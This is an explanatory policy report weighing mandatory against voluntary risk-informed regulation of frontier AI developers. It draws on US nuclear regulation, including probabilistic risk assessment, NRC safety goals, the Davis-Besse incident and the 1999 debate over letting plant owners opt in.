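# Mandatory versus voluntary risk-informed regulation of AI developers' safety management

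## What risk-informed regulation is, and what it means for a regime to be voluntary

Risk-informed regulation is a way of overseeing dangerous industries in which regulators base decisions on estimates of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, alongside engineering judgement and safety margins. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, has taken it furthest. Governments now face a similar problem with frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Officials want these companies to guard against serious harms, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, but they cannot list in advance the precautions that would work, and the companies know more about their own systems than officials do. So officials have to rely on each firm's safety management, meaning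 the people, procedures, records and decision rules it uses to find, limit and monitor the dangers of its own work. Should a government require AI developers to do this well and let outsiders check it, or should it invite them to?

Whether a regime is mandatory or voluntary is a separate question from how much freedom it gives firms over their precautions. A legislature can require every firm to control its risks but let firms choose their methods, and an industry body can write very detailed rules that no firm has to accept.

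### Kinds of regulation

A firm plans, acts, and then produces results, some of which harm other people. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage at which the government steps in.

Under prescriptive regulation, the government intervenes while the firm acts and specifies the measures it must take. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example that a regulator could require a chatbot to answer any request for self-harm instructions with details of a mental-health crisis line. Inspectors can check such a rule easily, but its effectiveness depends on how well the regulator understands the danger. Coglianese and Crum doubt that regulators have this knowledge for most of AI. They point out that a model barred from using race as a variable can still learn to discriminate from zip codes that correlate with race.

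Performance-based regulation sets a measurable result and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. A carmaker whose brakes rely on AI can reasonably face the same braking test as every other carmaker. The approach is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which have too many uses for any one test to cover. The white paper attached to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1999) also limits performance-based regulation to cases where a firm could miss its target without creating an immediate safety concern. The braking test meets that condition, since a car can fail it on a test track. A rule that no epidemic may begin with an AI model would not, because officials would discover a violation only after an epidemic had begun.

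Management-based regulation requires a firm to write, follow and review its own plan for controlling risk. For example, Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" for as long as the system is in use. In food safety, the US Department of Agriculture has since 1996 required meat and poultry processors to chart each stage of production, find the points at which they can control contamination, set their own limit for each point, and decide how often to check it and what to do when a reading is outside the limit. Inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the processor does not need approval for the plan beforehand.

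Coglianese and Lazer think this approach is most justified where the government cannot cheaply measure the harm and where firms vary too much, from one another or from year to year, for a single technical rule to fit them all. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. But a duty to plan can be weak. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write reduction plans and have a state-authorised planner certify them, but the firms do not have to carry out the plans and the public cannot read them.

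The record is somewhat encouraging. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food rules took effect. However, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judge the gains too small and unreliable for such strategies to become the mainstay of environmental protection. All of this evidence also concerns harms that happen often enough to count, and AI catastrophes will hopefully be too rare for that.

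Risk-informed regulation concerns how a regulator decides which dangers deserve attention, whatever form the resulting rule takes. The older, deterministic method starts from a fixed list of accidents that a plant must withstand. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, regulators using this method consider what can go wrong and what the consequences would be. Under the risk-informed method, they also consider how likely it is to happen. Suppose an AI developer estimates that thieves are far more likely to steal its model than users are to coax weapons advice out of the public version, and that the theft would do more damage. A risk-informed regulator would shift inspectors towards the developer's security but still require the developer to monitor for misuse, in case the estimate was wrong.

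A risk-based regulator would drop that last demand. In the NRC's vocabulary, a risk-based decision rests solely on the numerical results of the risk assessment. The Commission declined to endorse this approach, citing uncertainty in the calculations, including uncertainty about completeness, because an analyst can only add up the accidents that somebody has thought of. It still accepted calculations as a way to show that a firm meets certain fixed criteria, such as radiation dose limits. Completeness is a larger worry for AI models that are months old than it was for reactors, where analysts had decades of operating experience to draw on.

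These categories overlap in practice. The NRC explains the risk-informed approach to the public with an imagined law that requires every skydiving company to assess its own operation and reduce the biggest contributors to accidents. One company might fit automatic devices to its parachutes, while another might improve its training. This law is also management-based. In the same example, a performance-based law would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet, by whatever means. A workable regime for AI developers would probably be a similar mixture, in which developers must write and follow a plan and a regulator uses risk estimates to judge it.

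*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends something close to this. Regulation would begin with mandatory high-level principles, for example that frontier systems should be safe and secure, along with close oversight of developers and an urgent effort to build the regulator's expertise. More specific rules, such as a named protocol for testing dangerous capabilities, would mostly come later. The recommendation rests on seven stated assumptions. One is that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, which is a reason to leave the methods to them. Another is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which is a reason for compulsion. A reader who accepts the first of these but rejects the second has an argument for a flexible voluntary regime. Much of the disagreement over compulsory AI regulation is about whether developers'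 incentives match the public interest.

### Regulating the developer instead of each model

Organisations carry out safety management, so it matters whether the law applies to them. Most early proposals for regulating frontier AI applied to models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a regulator should focus on the company.

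They argue in part that training compute has become a poor proxy for danger. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computation when it runs, along with a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Lawmakers could instead apply the duty once a model shows some dangerous property, but developers would then have a reason not to look for it.

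The rest of the case concerns dangers that no list of model properties would capture. A developer may guard a powerful algorithm so carelessly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to catch such problems. Two models that are not alarming alone may be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a lapse in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products usually don't change after they ship. As an illustrative trigger, they suggest that the law cover any firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The requirements for covered firms are a separate matter, and could range from publishing information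 to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, since courts already look past such arrangements in company and banking law, and so few firms work at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious. They worry more that the approach covers too little. If dangerous capabilities spread, a firm well below the threshold could release a model that helps people make weapons. They reply that the leading firms would still pose distinctive risks and need distinctive oversight. This is plausible but doesn't address the smaller firms, for which they admit they have no very good answer. A spending threshold therefore excludes some possible sources of harm by design, and a voluntary regime adds another gap because firms above the threshold can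 opt out.

### What a firm still owes if it says no

Officials and companies use "voluntary" for arrangements that have little in common. The useful way to distinguish them is by what happens to a firm that declines to take part.

The loosest arrangement is a promise that the developer has no legal duty to keep. Several leading AI developers have published security frameworks of this kind. A developer that breaks its promise, or never makes one, risks its reputation but breaches no safety duty that a regulator could enforce.

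A regulator can also offer an optional alternative to a compulsory minimum, as US nuclear regulation has done. A plant that declines the new approach stays under the old rules, so the protection the public keeps depends on how good those rules are. Where AI developers face no compulsory minimum, an optional alternative amounts to a voluntary promise.

In a third arrangement, which the European Union uses for the most capable general-purpose models, the law imposes a duty and officials approve a voluntary code for meeting it. A developer that refuses to sign the code still has the duty and must show in some other way that it complies.

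Under a full mandate, every covered firm must carry out the safety management that the law requires, and the regulator can punish any firm that does not.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, sets out four options for the security of AI developers, ranging from mandatory to voluntary. In the most mandatory, a government agency would inspect all developers of high-risk models, with escalating fines and a power to suspend operations. In the most voluntary, developers would regulate themselves and share information with the government. The two options in between are a security authorisation for developers that want federal customers and a certificate from an industry consortium. Both would be voluntary to join but binding on members, which would face outside audits and could lose their authorisation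 or certificate.

Mitch and colleagues expect the government mandate to bring the most security and the widest compliance, but also the heaviest burden on industry, and they expect the reverse from self-regulation. They drew on seven existing US regimes and 17 interviews. Their ranking is informed judgement, because they say public data on security performance were too limited to draw firm conclusions about which approach works best.

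One of the cases, electricity reliability, changed from voluntary to compulsory regulation. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the electricity industry set up a body to run voluntary reliability standards, but some companies did not fully follow them. In a connected grid, one careless company can cause outages at its neighbours, and the industry body itself asked for legal powers. Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout until then.

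### Who joins: an invented example

Regulatory leverage is whatever a regulator can give, withhold or impose to change a firm's conduct. According to Mitch and colleagues, opt-in regimes use it to reward joining, and mandates use it to penalise refusing. An example with invented numbers shows why the amount of leverage matters. Costs, rewards and harm are in the same units. Five firms can join a safety programme that halves the harm a member would otherwise cause, and each member receives a reward worth 5.

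| Firm | Cost of joining | Expected harm outside | Expected harm inside | Joins for a reward of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| D | 8 | 30 | 15 | No |
| E | 16 | 100 | 50 | No |
| All five | 31 | 146 | 73 | |

Three of the five firms join, and total harm falls from 146 to 138. A mandate that all five obeyed would cut it to 73 and cost the firms 31. The voluntary programme also misses the firms whose spending would prevent the most harm. Each unit firm A spends prevents one unit of harm, while each unit spent by firm E would prevent about three.

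Suppose an official compares members with outsiders. Members cause an average of 2.7 units of harm each and outsiders 65, so members look 96% safer, but the programme only halves a member's harm. Most of the gap existed before anyone joined, when firms A, B and C were already 92% safer than D and E. This is self-selection, where the firms that choose to join a programme differ from those that do not.

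More leverage brings in more firms. With a reward of 10, firm D joins and total harm drops to 123. Firm E needs a reward above 16, and if every member gets the same amount, the programme must pay out more than 80 to obtain 31 worth of effort. Penalising outsiders is cheaper. If the reward stays at 5 and each outsider is charged 4, firm D joins, because joining leaves it 3 worse off and refusing leaves it 4 worse off. A penalty of 12 brings in firm E as well, so no firm pays the penalty, but the programme is then voluntary in name only. A mandate can likewise be optional in practice. If the law obliges all five firms to take part but the only sanction is a fine of 10, firm E pays the fine instead of taking part, and total harm is 123, the same as with the reward of 10.

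The example assumes that joining costs the most dangerous firms the most. These firms can instead be the most likely to join when membership mainly improves reputation and the firms with the worst records gain most from that (the chemical industry supplies real evidence on who joins). If the flat reward is replaced with a reputational gain worth a fifth of each firm's expected harm, Firm E gains 20 at a cost of 16 and joins, but no other firm finds it worthwhile. Total harm falls to 96, a far better result than before. Yet Firm E still causes 50 units of harm, compared with an average of 11.5 among the non-members, so an official who compared the two groups would conclude that the programme makes firms more dangerous.

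So a voluntary programme can go wrong because the wrong firms join, and officials may also be unable to measure its effect. A mandate that firms obey solves the first problem but may not solve the second, because once all five firms have joined on the same day, no firm is left outside for comparison. Officials could instead compare each firm with its own past. This gives the correct 50% in the example, but it works only if harm occurs often enough for a year's record to be informative. They could also admit volunteers by lottery and compare winners with losers. That would measure the programme's effect on firms A, B and C rather well, but D and E would still cause 130 of the original 146 units of harm.

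## How the US nuclear regulator uses risk estimates

The NRC has a large body of engineering rules that every plant must follow, whatever its owner's risk calculations show. It uses the calculations to decide which problems deserve attention, which changes to a plant are acceptable and how much pressure to put on a company whose performance declines.

### The licence and its fixed rules

A company needs an NRC licence to run a commercial reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but Congress never defined the phrase. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), the NRC's legal standard is reasonable assurance of such protection, "not the elimination of all risk". The NRC presumes that a plant meets the standard if it complies with the rules. If new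 information reveals an unforeseen hazard, the NRC can order the company to do more, regardless of cost.

Most of the rules are deterministic, meaning they are built on a fixed list of accidents. The NRC set out the details in a 1995 policy statement on risk assessment (Federal Register, 1995). For each accident on the list, known as a design-basis event, the company must install safety systems that can prevent or limit the harm even if one component fails. For example, a reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel, so a plant has at least two emergency diesel generators in case the grid goes down and one generator doesn't start. The rules also require engineering margins and quality assurance.

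Even this method relies on rough judgements of probability. Regulators left reactor vessel rupture off the list of events because they considered it too improbable. But the method doesn't rank the listed events by how much danger they contribute, and its single-failure test doesn't cover both generators failing together.

### How the calculation works

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) addresses both gaps. It uses the failure rates of parts and people to estimate how often each kind of accident will happen. An analyst begins with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or the loss of outside power, and estimates how many times a year it happens. The analyst then draws an event tree, which splits into a success branch and a failure branch at each safety system that should respond. Every path through the tree is a possible accident. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event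 multiplied by the probability of each failure along the path.

Those probabilities often come from fault trees. A fault tree starts from the failure of a whole system and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Adding up the frequencies of every path that ends in badly damaged fuel gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year.

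In one accident path, with invented numbers, a plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year. The probability that both diesel generators then fail is 0.002, and the probability that nobody restores power in time is 0.2.

0.03 × 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.000012

This path therefore contributes 1.2 core damage accidents per 100,000 years of operation. A full assessment would add the contributions from events such as pipe breaks, fires, floods and earthquakes, both when the reactor is running and when it is shut down.

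The 0.002 probability that both diesels fail has to include common causes, such as contaminated fuel in a shared tank or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both machines. If each diesel alone failed 3% of the time and the failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.0009, less than half of 0.002. An analyst who ignored common causes would therefore put this path at 0.54 in 100,000 and miss more than half of the risk.

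### From safety goals to working limits

A regulator can make little use of a core damage frequency without some idea of how low it should be. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, investigators told the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. The agency's independent advisory committee proposed trial goals in 1980, and the Commission adopted a final policy in 1986, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

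Under the policy, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of people nearby. The Commission took this to mean that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person within a mile of the plant. Plant operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles. Industry guidance for new reactor designs translates these goals into annual risks per person of about 5 in 10 million for sudden death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

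These goals cover only deaths. The NRC's staff had noted that contaminated land was a major harm to society from the Chernobyl accident, and in 2000 they suggested adding a statement about environmental harm. The Commission declined to issue a revised policy, and the 1986 text remains in effect.

Checking a plant against the goals directly is hard because the analyst has to trace an accident from the equipment failure to its effects on people downwind. The NRC therefore uses two simpler measures. One is core damage frequency, for which in 1990 the Commission endorsed a benchmark of less than 1 in 10,000 per year. If each of 100 reactors exactly met that benchmark, the fleet would average one core damage accident per century.

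The second measure concerns releases of radioactive material. The Commission first wanted large releases to happen less than once in a million years of operation. After several years, the staff concluded that any definition of "large" would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and they stopped work on it in 1993. The NRC later adopted the large early release frequency, which counts only accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby and could harm their health soon afterwards.

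The limit for this second measure is 1 in 100,000 per year. In the Federal Register's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), the NRC explained that the limit came from an earlier study of five plants. Analysts took the plants whose estimated risks were closest to the early-death goal and calculated the highest frequency of large early releases at which those plants would still meet it. They left some margin for accidents the study had not analysed, such as those during shutdown.

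The Commission decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain for these figures to serve as licensing requirements. The figures are benchmarks for judging rules and requests, and a plant doesn't break the law by exceeding one.

### Judging a change to a plant

The 1995 policy statement committed the NRC to using PRA more widely, as a complement to its deterministic rules. PRA results could help justify removing a needlessly strict requirement or adding a new one. One commenter complained that the policy leaned towards deregulation, and another feared it would add another layer of regulation. The statement itself did not require any company to perform a PRA.

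The main tool for putting the policy into practice is Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC issued in 1998 for companies that want to use risk estimates to support a change to their licence. In the 2018 revision, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a proposed change is expected to meet five principles:

1. It complies with current regulations, unless the company is explicitly asking for an exemption.
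2. It is consistent with defence in depth, the practice of having several layers of protection so that safety never depends on one of them.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
5. The company monitors the effects afterwards.

The risk calculation mainly serves the fourth principle. The guide sorts changes into three bands by how much they would add to each measure per reactor per year.

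| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers it, usually without a detailed estimate of the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it only if total core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 and total large early release frequency is below 1 in 100,000 |
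| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The NRC took the boundary between the middle and top bands from its guidelines for new demands on existing plants, which treat safety problems below that size as too small to justify a full analysis. The largest increase in risk that the agency will normally tolerate is therefore about the same size as the largest problem it would leave alone.

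Suppose the owner of the plant in the example wants to test its diesels less often, which would raise the probability of both failing from 0.002 to 0.0025. The path would then contribute 1.5 in 100,000 to the core damage frequency, an increase of 3 in a million, which falls in the middle band. The NRC would consider the request only if the plant's total core damage frequency was below 10 in 100,000, so all the other accident paths together must contribute less than 8.5 in 100,000. If one in twenty accidents on this path led to a large early release, the frequency of such releases would rise by 1.5 in 10 million, also in the middle band.

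The staff would then ask how sure the company was about its inputs. If the chance of failing to restore power were 0.7 instead of 0.2, the same change would add slightly more than 1 in 100,000 and fall in the top band. The company has to show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result. Staff also track cumulative effects, because four changes of this size would together exceed the top boundary even though each is acceptable alone. The boundaries are deliberately imprecise, and the NRC examines requests near them more closely.

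The staff would also consider the other four principles. Less testing weakens the plant's backup power, so the company would have to show that the remaining layers of protection were in reasonable balance. It might offer to keep a portable generator on site, but the guide recommends permanent engineered systems over measures that depend on plant workers acting correctly in an emergency. The company would also need to describe benefits proportionate to the added risk and have a way to notice if the diesels became less reliable than it had predicted. Both diesels fail together too rarely for a count of those failures to be useful, so the company would have to track each machine's failures separately.

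The NRC acknowledges that, in theory, it could let companies drop any safety measure that isn't needed for adequate protection and whose benefits don't justify its cost. Instead, it allows only small increases in risk, because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

### Checking plants while they run

A plant that was safe when licensed can deteriorate. In 1991 the NRC issued the Maintenance Rule, a performance-based rule that requires every company to monitor whether its maintenance works by tracking equipment against performance goals. The rule also covers equipment that the NRC doesn't classify as safety-related, because its failure can start an accident.

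Maintenance can also add risk, since a machine under repair isn't available in an emergency. In the example, taking one diesel out of service leaves a single machine that fails 3% of the time. During the repair, the path's frequency is 18 in 100,000 per year, fifteen times its normal value. One week of repair adds about as much risk as the permanent change above adds in a year.

According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Regulation Implementation Activities*, the original rule said that companies *should* assess the overall effect of having equipment out of service. The agency later decided that this was too weak, and in 1999 it changed the rule to require companies to assess and manage the risk from November 2000. It left most other uses of PRA voluntary.

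In April 2000 the agency also launched the Reactor Oversight Process nationwide. The process monitors each plant in areas the NRC calls cornerstones. Four concern reactor safety: the events that could start an accident, the systems that would limit it, the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material, and emergency preparedness. The others cover radiation exposure and security.

The NRC draws its evidence from performance indicators that companies submit, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and from its own inspections. Inspectors examine areas where the indicators would not be enough and check that companies report the indicators properly. Every plant receives a baseline programme of inspections. Staff use risk information to choose what to inspect and to grade what they find. The grades run from green through white and yellow to red. According to the advocacy group Public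 Citizen, yellow means "substantial" safety significance and red means "high".

A table called the action matrix links the results to the agency's response. If a plant does well, the NRC continues baseline inspections. As results worsen, it inspects the company's repairs and then investigates the causes of the decline. If performance becomes unacceptable, the NRC does not allow the plant to operate until the company corrects the problems. Minor violations usually bring no formal penalty, and the company corrects them through its own corrective programme. The NRC also publishes the indicators, findings and assessments, so neighbours and investors can see them.

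This gives the NRC leverage over companies at every level of performance, and they cannot opt out. But that leverage depends on the NRC learning about a problem in time.

### Early tests of the method

In 1975 the NRC published WASH-1400, the first large PRA of American reactors. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics soon attacked its apparent precision. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that event trees and fault trees were a sound method, but that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

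The accident at Three Mile Island two months later improved the method's reputation. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most, and the accident involved both a small leak and operator error. The two main investigations recommended wider use of PRA. The accident showed that the method could identify neglected dangers, but not that it could accurately estimate the overall frequency of accidents.

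NUREG-1150, an NRC study from 1991, applied better techniques to five plants. It was the basis for the limit on large early releases, and it estimated that the health risks at all five plants were well below the safety goals. That is reassuring, but it compares calculated risks with targets rather than with actual outcomes. Core damage is so rare that a few decades of operation can reveal a gross underestimate but can't confirm a figure like 1 in 20,000.

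The quality of the work also varied. In 1988 the NRC asked every operator to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most had responded with PRAs by 1995. The Commission concluded that the results did not provide a complete basis for regulatory decisions and asked the industry to standardise its methods and assumptions.

### Davis-Besse

The hardest test came at Davis-Besse, a FirstEnergy plant in Ohio. By autumn 2001 the NRC suspected that the metal tubes passing through the lid of the plant's reactor vessel had cracked. According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, by the anti-nuclear Nuclear Information and Resource Service, NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the reactor by 31 December. They then compromised with FirstEnergy and let the reactor run until 16 February 2002.

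In March, inspectors found that boric acid from a leak had eaten almost all the way through the 6-inch-thick steel lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the reactor's cooling water at that spot. The GAO (2004), the audit office of Congress, called it the most serious safety issue for the country's nuclear industry since Three Mile Island. The plant stayed shut for more than two years.

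Risk estimates had contributed to the delay. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant down for suspected damage, so it used Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers licence changes. In a status report of 30 November 2001, quoted by NIRS, NRC staff wrote that continued operation could raise the risk above the guide's normal limits and that the consequences "would not constitute undue risk" to the public. The NRC (2004) told the auditors that it was "not factually correct" to claim that its estimate exceeded the levels it generally accepts.

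The dispute over the number matters less than it seems, because even if the increase in risk was small, that would have satisfied only one of the guide's five principles. The others include compliance with the regulations and defence in depth, and a FirstEnergy vice president had acknowledged in November that the plant probably had leaks. According to CBS News, three engineering consultants hired by the GAO concluded that the NRC's reasons for the delay "lacked credibility". So the NRC can reasonably blame the way its staff applied the method. But a calculation that looks acceptable makes it easier to put off an expensive shutdown, and any regulator who uses such numbers will face the same temptation.

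The estimate also rested on incomplete information. NRC staff were considering cracked tubes and didn't know about the hole in the lid. Rust and boric acid on the lid were signs of the damage, and FirstEnergy had shown the NRC's resident inspector a photograph of them in 2000, which the GAO's report includes. The agency regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, so it had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. The Department of Justice later investigated whether the company had given the NRC complete and accurate information.

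The NRC later estimated that the plant had six chances in 1,000 of a meltdown during the year before the shutdown, according to a news story on the website Resilience. That is sixty times the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. In its preliminary analysis, the NRC ranked the danger as roughly equal to that of incidents at two other plants, Wolf Creek in 1994 and Catawba in 1996. However, an NRC structural study found that the reactor would probably have run safely for several more months, and that the steel lining would probably have withstood at least 125% of normal pressure. These findings are compatible with the risk estimate, since a plant with a risk of six in 1,000 would usually get through the year without a meltdown. The plant's doing so is therefore only weak evidence that the decision was sound.

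The NRC gave the damaged lid a red grade. In July 2003 it added a preliminary yellow finding for serious defects in the plant's emergency cooling systems, which might not have worked properly if the lid had failed.

### What the estimates leave out

The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in a PRA. First, analysts may have the wrong value for an input, such as a pump's failure rate. This is the easiest kind to handle, because they can give each input a range and calculate how the ranges affect the result. Second, they may have the wrong model of how something behaves, so they can try other plausible models. The NRC's examples include models of human performance and common-cause failures. Third, they may have left something out. This is the hardest kind to handle, and it was part of the Commission's reason for rejecting purely risk-based decisions.

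Poor management is one such omission. In 1995 the NRC noted that researchers were developing ways to include organisational factors, but according to the 2018 guide, analysts still cannot explicitly assess them. If careless management in the example doubled both the chance that the diesels fail and the chance that staff don't restore power in time, the path's frequency would quadruple to 4.8 in 100,000, although no single figure would look alarming. At Davis-Besse, the same company was responsible for both the corroded lid and the defective cooling systems, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

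The NRC's general reply is that ignorance is a problem for any kind of regulation. The older rules dealt with it by setting requirements that regulators hoped were strict enough, whereas a PRA at least exposes some of the gaps in knowledge and shows which ones matter. The NRC also keeps defence in depth and safety margins alongside the estimates, partly to protect the public from failures that nobody predicted.

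Layers of protection work well against accsidents that the risk estimates missed. A strong containment building, for example, can hold in radioactive material whether or not anyone foresaw the accident that released it. The layers protect less well against poor management, because one organisation maintains all those inside the plant and can neglect several at once. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee suggested a separate objective for how well a company runs its plant. The Commission agreed in 1990 that this was vital to safety, but it saw no way to measure it numerically in a way comparable to the other goals. The NRC therefore has to judge safety management mostly through inspections and performance records, even though its system of risk estimates is the most developed in any industry.

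## Why US nuclear plants were allowed to choose risk-informed rules

NRC inspectors use risk estimates at every plant, but a plant's owner can mostly decide whether to use them in its own engineering and maintenance. The NRC chose this arrangement between 1998 and 2001. Its staff set out the case for making risk-informed rules compulsory but recommended against doing so, partly because they expected owners to eventually adopt the rules voluntarily. There are now about 25 years of applications against which to check that prediction.

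### What the staff wanted to change

Part 50 of the NRC's regulations contains most of the engineering rules for reactors. In the 1990s these rules required special treatment for equipment that a plant would need in a design-basis event. For example, owners had to keep detailed quality records and show that the equipment could withstand an earthquake. But design-basis events are only a small fraction of the accidents in a PRA. A PRA could show that some specially treated equipment barely affected the risk, and that some ordinary equipment affected it a lot.

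In March 1996 the owner of the South Texas Project nuclear plant asked the NRC to relax quality assurance requirements for low-risk equipment, and the NRC agreed in November 1997. The owner then found that separate rules on earthquakes and harsh operating conditions still applied to the same equipment, so much of the extra work remained.

In December 1998 the NRC's most senior staff official presented a broader plan to the five commissioners who run the agency. *Options for Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (Travers, 1998), known as SECY-98-300, proposed to start by redefining which equipment needed special treatment. Low-risk equipment would stay in the plant and still have to work, but owners could maintain it to ordinary industrial standards. Equipment that the old rules had overlooked would gain requirements if it mattered to the risk. Later, the NRC might also revise the list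 of design-basis events.

Travers estimated that the first step would save owners 1% to 10% of their operating and maintenance costs. Across the industry that meant $100 million to $1 billion a year, or roughly $1 million to $10 million per reactor. Travers supported this rough planning figure with an email from an executive at Southern California Edison, who thought savings of at least 1% were achievable and whose company stood to gain from lighter rules. The NRC would need an estimated 25 to 50 staff-years of work, about the same whether the new rules were compulsory or optional, so its own costs had little to do with the choice between them.

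### The arguments over compulsion

A mandate would have put every owner under one set of rules and spread both the safety benefits and the savings across the whole industry. The NRC would not have had to oversee two classes of company, one risk-informed and the other not. After 1988, owners examined their plants for severe-accident weaknesses and identified more than 500 safety improvements. NRC staff had promised to check whether owners carried these out, and a mandate would have brought the important ones under the agency's normal oversight.

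However, Travers noted that many companies opposed any compulsory use of risk information, and he expected them to fight to limit the changes if the NRC made them compulsory. Some owners had little PRA expertise and would have to pay for it. Others expected to close their plants soon and would have less time to recover the cost. Travers also worried that sweeping compulsory changes would make people think existing plants were less safe than they should be, although the NRC had judged them safe.

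The most serious obstacle to making risk-informed rules mandatory was the backfit rule. It allows the NRC to impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if the requirement would increase safety substantially and the increase would justify the cost, with exceptions such as requirements needed for adequate protection. *Risk-Informed Regulation Implementation Plan* (Travers, 2000) traced the rule to the NRC's presumption that plants that comply with its regulations are already safe enough.

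Compulsory risk-informed rules could not easily meet either condition. To use the adequate-protection exception, the NRC would have had to show that its existing rules no longer protected the public, and it believed they still did. To pass the ordinary test, it would have had to show a substantial safety gain from a package that also removed many requirements. The expected savings could not make up for a small safety gain, because the first step of the test concerns safety alone. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of experts, had reached the same conclusion nine days earlier in *Proposed Commission Paper Concerning Options for Risk-Informed Revisions* (1998). It saw "really no choice" but to make the new rules voluntary, since a backfit analysis would be "virtually impossible to do".

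The Commission had slightly more freedom than this suggests. The backfit rule is one of the NRC's own regulations, and Travers said there were several ways to deal with it, although he expected the industry to oppose them all. In the same period the Commission made the risk assessments under the Maintenance Rule compulsory. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), Commissioner McGaffigan did not want to delay this change because staff had found plants running at full power without assessing or controlling risky combinations of equipment outages. So the NRC did make a voluntary practice compulsory when it had evidence that owners were neglecting it.

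Much of the case for voluntary adoption depended on the compulsory rules that still applied to owners who declined, and AI developers have no comparable rules. The backfit rule is more relevant to AI, as a warning that if a legislature starts with light duties and promises to add to them only after proof of a substantial benefit, the regulator may find them very hard to strengthen later.

### Taking the relief and leaving the duties

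Another problem with voluntary adoption was that an owner might want only the parts of the new rules that saved money. The NRC called this selective implementation, or cherry-picking. In an example Travers gave, an owner could use risk estimates to justify less quality assurance and testing for low-risk parts of the emergency power system. The same estimates might show that the plant's gas turbine generators or startup feedpumps were important, even though the old rules did not class them as safety-related. A cherry-picking owner would take the reductions but give those machines no extra attention.

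As an invented example, suppose the relief would add 2 in a million per year to the plant's core damage frequency and better care of the neglected machines would remove 5 in a million. Making both changes would reduce the frequency by 3 in a million, while taking only the relief would raise it by 2 in a million. The NRC might still approve the relief alone, because Regulatory Guide 1.174 allows increases of that size at plants whose total risk is low enough.

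Travers therefore recommended letting owners refuse the new rules but requiring those who accepted any of them to accept them all. On 8 June 1999 the NRC announced that the commissioners had approved voluntary adoption but rejected the all-or-nothing requirement. They considered the requirement premature because nobody had drafted the rules yet. They also feared that it would discourage owners from volunteering their plants as pilots, which the agency needed to test the new approach.

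The commissioners' reasons differed. Chairman Jackson preferred to make the changes compulsory unless staff found that the changes could not satisfy the backfit rule. McGaffigan could not imagine that they would. He accepted that a voluntary approach would work only if owners adopted the new rules widely, as they had with an earlier option for testing containment buildings for leaks. Commissioners Dicus and Diaz supported the ban. Dicus wrote that the purpose had never been to let companies use risk information only where it saved them money.

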